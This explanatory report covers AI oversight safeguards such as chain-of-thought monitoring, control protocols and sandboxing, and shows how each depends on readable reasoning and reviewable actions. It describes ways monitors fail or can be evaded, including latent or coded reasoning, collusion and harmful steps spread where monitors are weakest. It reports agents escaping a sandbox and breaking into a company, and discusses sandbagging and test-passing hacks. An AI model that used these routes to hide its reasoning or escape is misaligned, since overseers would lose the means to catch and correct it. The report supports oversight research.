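# How AI oversight safeguards depend on readable reasoning and reviewable actions

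## What are oversight safeguards, and how do they differ from training a model's goals?

Oversight safeguards (or oversight-structure safeguards) are measures that watch, check or limit an AI system from outside instead of changing its goals. They include programs that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, engineers who must approve a command before it runs, and permission systems that keep a model out of a database. Developers use them alongside training, which works on the model itself, because no training method yet guarantees good behaviour in every situation. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties before a model's release, during its use or after an incident. Most oversight safeguards also try to stop what they detect.

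### How language models, reasoning models and agents work

Most of the systems these safeguards apply to are large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer turns the previous layer's output into something more abstract. In a network for images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input.

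A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. The network takes the tokens x₁, …, xₜ and computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), in a single run from its first layer to its last, called a forward pass. The software around the network picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred forward passes, all with the same weights.

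During each pass, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and the model does all its work toward the next token in them. The company that runs the model can record all of these activations, but people cannot read them directly, as they can the token that the pass produces. Much of the argument about oversight depends on this difference.

Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples, mostly written by people. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises others. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

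A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through rewards for correct results, to write at length before it answers. This text, called its chain of thought (CoT), consists of ordinary tokens, each produced by one forward pass as in any other language model. Every later pass can draw on these tokens, so the text serves as a scratchpad. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered that this was a sugar cube and justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, rejected the pencil and the candle as poor fits, and answered coffee.

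An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file for notes. Software known as scaffolding connects the model to its tools and runs a loop. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, which is short text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model continues from there. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent with access to a company's servers to find out why the nightly backup fails. The agent reasons that a disk may be full and calls a command that lists disk usage. It reads that one disk has almost no space left, reasons that old log files are the likely cause, and calls a command to delete them. Each call is a separate event and is only text until the scaffolding carries it out, so a check can go in before that happens.

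For oversight, the current paradigm means large transformer language models that developers train on human text and then by reinforcement learning, and that reason in text and act through discrete tool calls. The term often has a wider meaning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defines the current paradigm as scaling computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and developing algorithms that make better use of both. A model that did all of its reasoning in activations could still fit this definition, but not the narrower one. The narrower definition matters for oversight because overseers need reasoning they can read.

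### Goals, behaviour and oversight

Suppose the company fears that its coding agent will misuse its access, for example by deleting customer records or quietly switching off a security check so that a failing test passes. The company and the developer that supplies the model can respond in three ways.

Developers can try to train the agent to have the goal of keeping the company's systems working and secure, so that it leaves the security check alone even in situations nobody thought of during training. If this worked, they would have little to guard against except honest mistakes. But training acts on a model's outputs, and many different goals can produce the same outputs. Bengio and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but generalises wrongly to new data. For example, the coding agent might learn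 the goal of passing tests when the developer meant it to write correct code, and nobody would notice until it found a way to pass the tests with bad code.

Training the agent's behaviour is a more modest aim. The developer rewards and penalises conduct so that the agent asks before it deletes anything, refuses to copy customer data and reports what it has changed. This can work very well in situations like those covered in training, but it doesn't show why the agent complies. Shah and colleagues point out that when training against an evaluator seems to have removed a bad behaviour, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the evaluator can no longer detect. In practice both aims rely on much the same techniques, and Shah and colleagues place them in a single line of defence. But when the agent meets something new, a developer who trained its behaviour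 needs the habit to carry over, while one who trained its goals needs to have instilled the right goal.

Oversight safeguards monitor and restrict what an AI agent does without changing the model's weights. The company gives the agent its own account with access only to the servers it needs. It logs every command, has a second model read the logs, and holds back certain commands until an engineer approves them. Shah and colleagues describe these measures as a second line of defence in case training has failed. They take the approach from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, roughly as a careful firm would treat an employee who might be a spy. The controls can be tighter than for an employee because the agent's tasks are narrower. A coding agent may need only read access to the internet and write access to a short list of sites, whereas a human engineer's work is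 too varied for such limits.

Training and oversight partly overlap. Training can lead an agent to ask for permission, for example, but the request is useful only if a person then reviews the action.

Oversight also achieves less than a good goal would. It may keep a badly motivated agent from wrecking the servers, but it will not make the agent do its best work. Shah and colleagues consider this a serious limit when AI systems help build their successors. An aligned model would try its best to align the next one, and defences against severe harm cannot make a misaligned model do the same.

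### Monitors, reviewers and control protocols

In CoT monitoring, an automated system, usually another language model, reads an agent's chain of thought together with other relevant information and flags anything that looks suspicious. The company can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. If the coding agent writes that the test fails because of the security check and would pass with the check off, the monitor can flag this before the agent changes anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, report that misbehaving models often state their intention explicitly, as in "Let's hack". They attribute this to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which mostly rewards the final result and does not grade the chain of thought. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that a model has learned to keep out of its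 answers. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought. CoT monitoring depends on the relevant reasoning being in the text and on the monitor being able to understand it.

Human review of actions is the older idea. With a human in the loop, people keep the authority to decide by approving actions before the system executes them. When the coding agent proposes to delete a database, for example, the scaffolding stops and waits for an engineer. If an action can be undone, the engineer may instead check the logs afterwards. Shah and colleagues suggest that agents ask for approval before consequential steps and explain their plans, so that users can catch a misaligned agent that is not yet capable enough to hide what it is doing. They also expect users to want fewer interruptions as agents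 become more reliable. Bengio and colleagues consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications, but say it is limited by how quickly people can decide and by automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

A control protocol is a set of rules for using a possibly misaligned model so that it cannot cause severe harm even if it tries. It combines monitors, reviewers and restrictions, and specifies what happens when a monitor or reviewer raises an alarm. For example, the company might have a cheap monitor score every command the coding agent proposes and send the most suspicious ones to an engineer. Researchers evaluate these protocols under the worst-case assumption that the model is trying to get around them.

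UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where overseers could look: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the messages that agents send to one another. The safeguards described here draw mainly on the chain of thought and on actions, which people can read without first decoding the network.

### Whatever the model wants, and whatever the model is

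Oversight looks more likely than training to survive a change in AI technology. Training methods depend on how a system learns, so a technique for adjusting a transformer's weights may have no counterpart in a machine that learns differently. Developers who have instilled a good goal in one model must also start again with the next. The case for oversight doesn't depend on what the model's goals are or how it acquired them. The essay *Option control* describes the extreme case, in which an AI has no option that would lead to a takeover with any non-trivial probability. Its motivation then stops mattering for that particular risk, though it still matters for other aims. Similarly, a coding agent that cannot access customer records cannot delete them, whether maliciously or by accident, and the same restriction will apply to its replacement.

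Organisations reason about their staff in much the same way. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer does not need to know which of its clerks are honest, and it keeps the rule when a new clerk arrives. But the rule depends on clerks making transfers one at a time, slowly enough for a second person to read the form, and being unable to move the money without a form.

The company is in the same position as the bank when it replaces its coding agent. Suppose the new model solves harder problems, does most of its reasoning in activations and issues thousands of commands. Its goals may be no worse than the old model's. The access restrictions still work, at least against abilities the old model also had. But the CoT monitor has almost nothing to read, and the engineer who used to approve deletions now gets more requests than anyone could review.

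Taylor, whose report draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have, and that many of these are likely to erode. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, expect the current paradigm to last for the foreseeable future, because it has a head start in expertise and investment and no alternative shows comparable progress. They accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different paradigm took over. But they define the paradigm broadly, and they allow that latent reasoning, which takes place in activations instead of written text, might bring significant gains in performance. Even if their forecast is right, AI systems could therefore stop producing the written reasoning that CoT monitoring depends on.

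Oversight safeguards are meant to work regardless of a model's goals, but they may work only if the model reasons in readable text and acts in steps that someone has time to check.

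## Which features of today's AI does each safeguard assume?

The argument that oversight safeguards depend on today's kind of AI has several parts, set out below. A reader can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

1. Each oversight safeguard works only because the AI system has certain features, such as reasoning that people can read.
2. These features are contingent: they come from the way developers happen to build and train models today, and a capable AI system could lack them.
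3. Developers will probably build systems that lack some of these features.
4. No other safeguard is ready to do the same work without them.

If all four premises are true, oversight will probably weaken unless developers keep the features that safeguards depend on or find substitutes in time. Taylor comes close to defending the whole argument, in more careful terms. Premise 1 is the weakest as worded, because "each" covers safeguards as different as a program that reads a model's reasoning and a server with no network connection. Testing it requires identifying which features each safeguard uses. Researchers often speak of legibility, which is how well people or monitors can understand a system's reasoning and actions. But the term covers at least seven features, and a system could lose one and keep the others.

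### What "legibility" includes

Today's reasoning models write out their reasoning, though intelligence doesn't require it. Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, writes that ten years ago researchers expected agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where overseers could study their behaviour but not their goals or plans. Korbak considers it luck that this didn't happen. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point to research models that already reason in continuous internal states, though no developer has confirmed using this design in a leading model.

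A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues separate necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing, from propensity, where it tends to write anyway. Necessity arises because a forward pass can do only so many steps in sequence (a limit that researchers measure as opaque serial depth), so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. On easier tasks the model writes out of propensity, which training could change. *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026) found that language models struggle with complex multi-step planning when they cannot write anything down. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, according to Davies and Bearman, reported that the set of tasks the model can complete without any chain of thought is "greatly expanded". Both findings can be true, because there may well be a ceiling that can move within months.

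Even text that a model needs may not mean what it appears to mean. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three ways this can happen, with a test for each. A model may reach its answer first and write the justification afterwards, in which case it still answers correctly when researchers remove the text. It may do its reasoning in its activations while it writes, in which case meaningless filler works as well as the original words. Or the words may carry a coded meaning, in which case a paraphrase that keeps only their ordinary meaning leads to a wrong answer. The first two tests are most informative on hard tasks, because a model can answer an easy question without its chain of thought even when the text is accurate.

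Overseers also rely on agents acting through separate steps that a person can understand. A step can be separate but still hard to understand. For example, a change to four thousand lines of code may be a single step, but the engineer who has to approve it may not understand it. More now depends on these steps than before. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for directly editing files, running code or making financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

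There must also be enough time between a warning sign and the harm for somebody to stop the agent. That gap can be long even when the agent works fast. In summer 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

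Agents mostly communicate with each other in text. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* recounts that the agents in the Hugging Face incident found shared infrastructure they could communicate through. The article can quote their messages because they were in words. If the agents had exchanged activations instead, investigators would have had only numbers to decode.

The last assumption is that a weaker model can still follow what a stronger one is doing. A developer that suspects its best model of misconduct cannot safely ask a copy of that model to judge, so it may rely on an older, weaker model that it trusts. In practice, one frontier agent typically monitors another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This narrows the gap in ability, but models from the same family may share blind spots. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas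 para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor a reason, so the exact figures should not be generalised, but they show that giving a monitor more text to read can make it miss more violations.

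### What each safeguard needs

In the table, "needs" means a safeguard cannot do its main job without the feature. "Helps" means it works better with the feature, and a dash means the feature makes little difference. The entries are judgements about how each safeguard works, not measurements.

| Safeguard | Reasoning is in text | Hard tasks require the text | Text means what it says | Actions are separate and clear | Actions are slow enough to stop | Agents' messages are readable | Weaker trusted model can follow | What fails first if a feature goes |
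|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT monitoring | Needs | Helps | Needs | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Warning before the model acts |
| Action monitoring | – | – | – | Needs | Helps | Helps | Helps | Detection of harm made up of ordinary-looking steps |
| Human approval | Helps | – | Helps | Needs | Needs | Helps | Helps | Real scrutiny, while the approval step remains |
| Control protocols | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needs | Needs | Helps | Needs | The estimate of how much harm could get through |
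| Incident investigation | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needs | – | Helps | Helps | The explanation of why the model did it |
| Sandboxing and permissions | – | – | – | Helps | – | Helps | – | The match between permissions and safe uses |

Davies and Bearman describe CoT monitoring as dependent on a series of conditions. The text must exist, be necessary for complex reasoning, be in readable language and reflect the real computation. The monitor must then catch the harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something to what the actions already show. The table applies the necessity condition less strictly, because a monitor can catch a model that writes out a bad plan from habit. Necessity matters when the text looks innocent and the company wants to conclude that the model planned nothing bad. Without readable reasoning, the company loses its early warning. *What is neuralese?* (the term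 commonly refers to reasoning in activations) argues that overseers would then have to catch harmful behaviour as it happens, and would also find it harder to trace events afterwards.

Action monitoring does not use the model's reasoning. Taylor calls it a floor, meaning that it provides baseline oversight where a harmful action is plainly incriminating but is not sufficient on its own. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. An unauthorised deletion is visible in a single command, but a strategy may consist of twenty commands, any of which a conscientious engineer might have issued. Of the three, strategies are therefore probably what a monitor that sees only commands will miss first.

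Human approval requires the reviewer to understand the request and have time to refuse it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly says that oversight depends on people being able both to monitor a system and to intervene. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites military targeting systems where a person was still formally in charge, but officers approved outputs in as little as twenty seconds without examining how the system had classified its targets. Readable reasoning also helps reviewers less than one might expect. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that coding agents supply their own explanation with the code, and that reviewers tend to accept the stated intent.

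Incident investigators need records they can understand, but the speed of the original actions matters little to them because they work after the fact. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems generate extensive logs, chains of thought and activations, which make their work more auditable than equivalent human work. However, Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would face impractical costs if it logged every reasoning step and tool call of its agents. Without written reasoning, investigators can still establish what happened but may not find out why. For example, a low test score alone doesn't show whether a model could not do the task or deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* observes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning.

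Sandboxes and permissions depend on almost none of the listed features. They do require every action to go through an interface the company controls, and someone must configure that interface correctly. Understanding the agent's actions helps the company decide which permissions to grant. Otherwise, it may grant a permission for a harmless purpose without realizing that the permission also allows a harmful use.

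### The assumptions behind control protocols

Control protocols need many of the same things as the monitors, reviewers and restrictions they combine. UK AISI describes these protocols as action monitoring plus the ability to block a suspicious output, roll it back or resample it (ask the model for another). A simple calculation shows what a protocol needs to keep the chance of severe harm low.

Suppose the protocol catches each harmful step with probability *r*, and severe harm takes *m* such steps. If detections are independent, the model completes the harm undetected with probability (1 − *r*)^*m*. With *r* = 0.5, that probability is 50% for a harm that takes one step and about 3% for a harm that takes five. Developers estimate *r* by having a red team of people or models play the misaligned model in tests.

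That estimate assumes a limit on what the model can plan unseen. If the model can work out a better plan than the red team found, the true *r* is lower than the measured one. The steps also stop being independent, since a good plan would place all of them where the monitor is weakest. At present, the limit exists partly because models have to write out hard reasoning, where a monitor can read it. A developer can establish another limit by testing what the model can do without writing, provided the model does not sandbag the test. The table therefore marks written reasoning as helpful to control protocols but not necessary.

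The protocol also assumes a trusted monitor, meaning one that developers are confident will not collude with the model it watches. They are often confident because the monitor is too weak to scheme effectively. But a weak monitor may not understand a strong model's code, and then its suspicion scores are a poor guide to which actions are dangerous.

Finally, people can check only a few actions. If reviewers can examine 20 of 1,000 actions a day, they will see a harmful one only if it ranks among the most suspicious 2%. At 100,000 actions a day, it must rank in the top 0.02%. All of these assumptions can fail together, because a more capable model can plan more without writing down its reasoning, is harder for a trusted monitor to follow and is given more work. The experts UK AISI consulted disagreed about whether action monitoring and control would be enough to prevent harm.

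### How likely are these features to disappear?

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI paper by Taylor and four co-authors, makes the fullest case for premises 2 and 3. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, NGOs and academia, as well as a literature review and the authors' own analysis. The paper examines five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations, its memory, and training that aims to make it more honest. For each, it identifies what oversight relies on, how that could degrade and what might preserve it.

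The report names more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. A latent reasoning architecture could replace written reasoning. Models could recognise tests and behave differently in them, which Taylor says already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. Memory could move from text into vectors, or a model could keep updating its weights between sessions, so the system in use would differ somewhat from the one people tested. The report attributes much of the pressure on oversight to larger training runs, more capable models and deployment with more autonomy in more complex environments.

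The report rates the routes for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The highest severity grade is for problems that would substantially compromise a channel of oversight and leave no clear fallback. Taylor is uncertain about any particular route, but judges from the overall evidence that oversight is likely to degrade unless someone intervenes.

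That inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how connected the routes are. If there were ten independent routes with a 20% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If all ten depended on a single cause, it could be as low as 20%. The real routes must fall somewhere between these two cases, because growing capability drives many of them at once. The ratings are also judgements by people who work on the problem. Taylor's informal view is that when today's AI systems deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them.

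Later measurements support the pessimistic side. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the relevant properties in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. They reported in December that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after pre-training can reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. This matters for OpenAI's own safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), because the company calls monitorability a core pillar of them.

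A developer can lose one of these features unintentionally. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend this.

Premise 4, that no substitute is ready, also holds for now. Taylor finds that developers have begun to use simple probes (small classifiers that look for patterns in activations), but that more advanced methods are not mature enough for broad safety-critical use. OpenAI, for example, still relies on text for some of its most important monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first layer of the company's monitoring system uses activation probes. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from the coding agent Codex skip that layer because the probes are so sensitive, and go straight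 to an AI reviewer that examines reasoning and tool use.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering. It found that latent reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor, and that the outcome depended on the task and the monitor. This result is encouraging and gives some reason to think that premise 4 could become false, although those tasks are very different from an agent spending a day on a company's servers.

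### Does the argument prove too much?

A critic might say that containment and permissions clearly depend little, if at all, on the current kind of AI, so the argument that oversight depends on it must contain a mistake.

The incidents of 2026 give this objection some support. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that a contractor accidentally gave models internet access during security tests, and the models then attacked real organisations. The fault was in the configuration, and more readable reasoning would not have fixed it. In a separate UK AISI evaluation, also misconfigured, a model's attempt to cheat from outside the institute's systems set off a security alert but did no damage.

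The objection refutes premise 1 as worded, because some safeguards need hardly any of the seven features. But containment causes little inconvenience only while the agent has little to do. An agent that is allowed to delete old log files to free up disk space can use the same command to delete the record of its own mistakes, and the permission system cannot distinguish the two. The company can withdraw the permission and go back to clearing disks by hand, or it can keep the permission and have a monitor or an engineer judge each deletion. The second option requires clear actions, time to stop them and perhaps the agent's written reasons.

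Oversight safeguards depend on features of today's AI to different degrees. If written reasoning disappeared, chain-of-thought monitoring would lose nearly all its value, and investigators would lose their best evidence of motive. Control protocols would still work, though the estimates behind them would be less certain, and permission systems would barely change. A company could still contain a coding agent, but mainly by giving it less access, so the agent would do less of the work the company wanted done.

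## Why do today's models reason in readable text?

Written reasoning takes a lot of computation because each token requires another forward pass. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons that models still produce so much of it. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks (necessity), and they tend to do so on easier ones even when they don't need to (propensity). Necessity follows from the design of the network, while the evidence for propensity comes from observing models' behavior. Neither reason explains why people can read the reasoning, which depends on the text the models learned from.

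### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer computes a separate set of activations for each token at every layer. It computes each set from the activations at the layer below, both for that token and for the tokens before it. Information can therefore move from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but not from a higher layer back to a lower one. If the network computes a result in layer 40, layer 10 cannot use it, even a thousand tokens later.

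The only way around this is to write a token. After the top layer finishes, the software picks a token and feeds it into the first layer of the next forward pass, so every layer can use what the token expresses. A model with 62 layers can pass a result through at most 62 layers without writing anything, however long its input is. If it writes 500 tokens and then answers, the longest route runs through 501 forward passes, or about 31,000 layers.

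This route is also narrow. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token it chooses conveys at most 18 bits of information. Internally, the network represents the same token with 1,152 numbers. In a long calculation, the model has to pass its intermediate results through this narrow route repeatedly, much as a person doing long division has to write down the remainders. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory.

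The limit applies to the number of sequential steps, not the total computation. A transformer can do an enormous amount of computation in parallel within one forward pass, and none of it has to appear in the text.

### Tasks that require a chain of thought

Transformers can do some tasks in parallel, such as using attention to combine a whole list at once and determine whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a single layer was enough. Working out the final order of five cards after a list of shuffles is harder to do in parallel, because each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers can handle lists of every length.

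A chain of thought removes this limit. Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit of T simple logic gates can. Their claim that transformers can do less without those tokens relies partly on unproved conjectures, though most complexity theorists accept them.

A developer also needs to know whether training could teach a particular model to do without its reasoning text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for every standard transformer, however it was trained. If the model's chain of thought is replaced with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on what the chain said, its accuracy cannot exceed the task's ceiling, which is the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. For some versions of the card-shuffling task, that ceiling is no better than guessing.

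They tested this on small transformers, using a set of 60 possible shuffles, so a random guess is right about 1.7% of the time. Models that wrote out the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 shuffles, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the text. Models trained without a chain of thought did well on short lists and failed on long ones, though deeper models could handle longer lists. The theorem therefore shows that there is a limit and that adding layers raises it, but not where it lies for a large commercial model.

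The results on ordinary mathematics are less conclusive. Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition-style problems. But nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems without written reasoning, and a model that learned to reason in text may do badly without it even where another model could manage. The experiment does show that the content of the text matters, because shuffling its individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing it, although shuffling its sentences did not reduce accuracy.

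### Measuring how much a model can do between tokens

These proofs do not establish how much reasoning a given model can do between one token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. The most obvious measure, the number of layers, is imprecise because "layer" has no fixed meaning. An attention layer performs more sequential steps than a simple layer, and engineers disagree about whether rescaling the activations counts as a layer.

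They therefore use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit here is a diagram of the whole calculation, made of gates that each perform one simple operation, such as addition, on one or two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that can work at the same time count as one step, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

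A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, excluding circuits vastly larger than the network. Without this exclusion, almost any calculation would look shallow, because a giant table could list the right output for every possible input.

Finally, the definition needs a set of interpretable nodes, points in the calculation whose contents people can understand. In a standard language model, these are the tokens, including those in the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one interpretable node to another that passes through no others in between. In symbols, it is the maximum of Depth(*f*ᵤ) over all interpretable nodes *u*, where *f*ᵤ is the function that computes *u* from the interpretable nodes before it.

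Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The hidden units then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two gates each add a pair at the same time and a third gate then adds the two sums. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

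| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

The first hidden layer needs no addition because there is only one input. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight units would add one step to each sum and bring the total to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units would bring it to 13. Adding layers therefore increases depth much faster than widening them.

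The same method works for a full language model. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. In 52 of them, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and each of these layers contributes 185 steps. In the other ten, attention covers the whole context, and each contributes 165 + 2 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the context. Converting tokens to activations at the start, and activations to a token at the end, takes another 52 steps. The total is:

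52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

At the model's full context of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T is 17 after rounding up, and the bound is 11,662. Context length hardly affects the bound, since going from a single token to the maximum adds only 340 steps, or 3%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth bound of O(L(log T + log D)) for transformers in general. L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the sequence, and D is the number of activations that represent each token within a layer (5,376 in Gemma 3 27B). The O means that depth grows no faster than a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. Each layer adds up numbers across D activations, which takes about log D steps, and attention also adds up numbers across T tokens, which takes about log T steps. The layers run one after another, so the total depth is L times that of one layer.

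The number of tokens appears only inside a logarithm because every token is interpretable and therefore ends the opaque path. If people could no longer understand the tokens, the path would continue through them, and a 1,000-token chain of thought would make it roughly a thousand times as long.

### What opaque serial depth does not show

All of these figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally infeasible. Researchers instead find a circuit that works and calculate its depth. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 5,728 with an automatic calculator and 4,490 by hand. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, got 1,954 for the same model, partly by allowing more powerful gates and partly by arranging more of the work in parallel. A model's figure is therefore of little use unless it can be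 compared with another model's, calculated in the same way.

Researchers also have to decide which nodes are interpretable, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token at a time. The model's opaque serial depth was 28.6 times that of the comparable standard model if its intermediate states were treated as uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if they were treated as interpretable.

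Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a node is interpretable. Researchers can test whether people or monitors can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's contents. They can also ask what training optimised the node to do, since a node trained to imitate human writing is more likely to make sense to people. Both involve judgement. Sheffield and colleagues want a figure that a company can work out before it trains a model, so they use a more permissive rule. Roughly, tokens count as interpretable if the model first learned them from material humans can understand and its developer has not directly retrained it to use them as another kind of data. Under this rule, a model still has a low opaque depth even if ordinary reinforcement learning has turned its chain of thought into gibberish.

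Even with agreed nodes and a tight bound, depth measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, not how much it does. For example, Sheffield and colleagues found that about 12,200 steps of depth in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, come from a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. The routine contains no learned weights, so it could not hold a plan.

A model can also learn to do more reasoning in a forward pass of the same depth. Developers can train it to do several steps of its old chain of thought in a single pass, so those steps no longer appear in the text. OpenAI's study of monitorability found that better pre-training has a similar effect.

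Depth has been growing slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from the record of open models and the growth in computing power that it would increase by a factor of about 1.22 a year in standard transformers, doubling every three to four years. GPT-6 Astra may depart from the standard design by running some layers more than once per token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, considers this likely but unconfirmed, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra still has to write down any reasoning that needs many more steps than one pass allows. But the set of tasks that need written reasoning can shrink much faster than depth grows.

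### Why necessity gives stronger assurance

Suppose a monitor reads everything a company's coding agent wrote in a day and finds nothing suspicious. How much the company can conclude from this depends on what it is worried about.

If the worry is that the agent switched off a security check to make a test pass, the clean text proves little. The idea takes almost no reasoning, so the agent could have had it without writing it down. The company would be relying on propensity, the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The clean text is still some evidence, because models often do write such things down. In his talk on the subject, Korbak says that models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought even when researchers tell them to. But further training can change this tendency. Korbak and colleagues mention that a penalty for long chains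 of thought might teach a model to skip steps that a monitor needs to see, and that a model might learn that someone is reading its reasoning.

An elaborate scheme to weaken the company's defences, which the agent adjusts over a day as engineers change the code, probably needs far more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. The agent would therefore have to write down some of its reasoning, whatever its habits. If the monitor can understand the agent's text, then text that shows no sign of such a scheme is evidence that there wasn't one. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand it by default.

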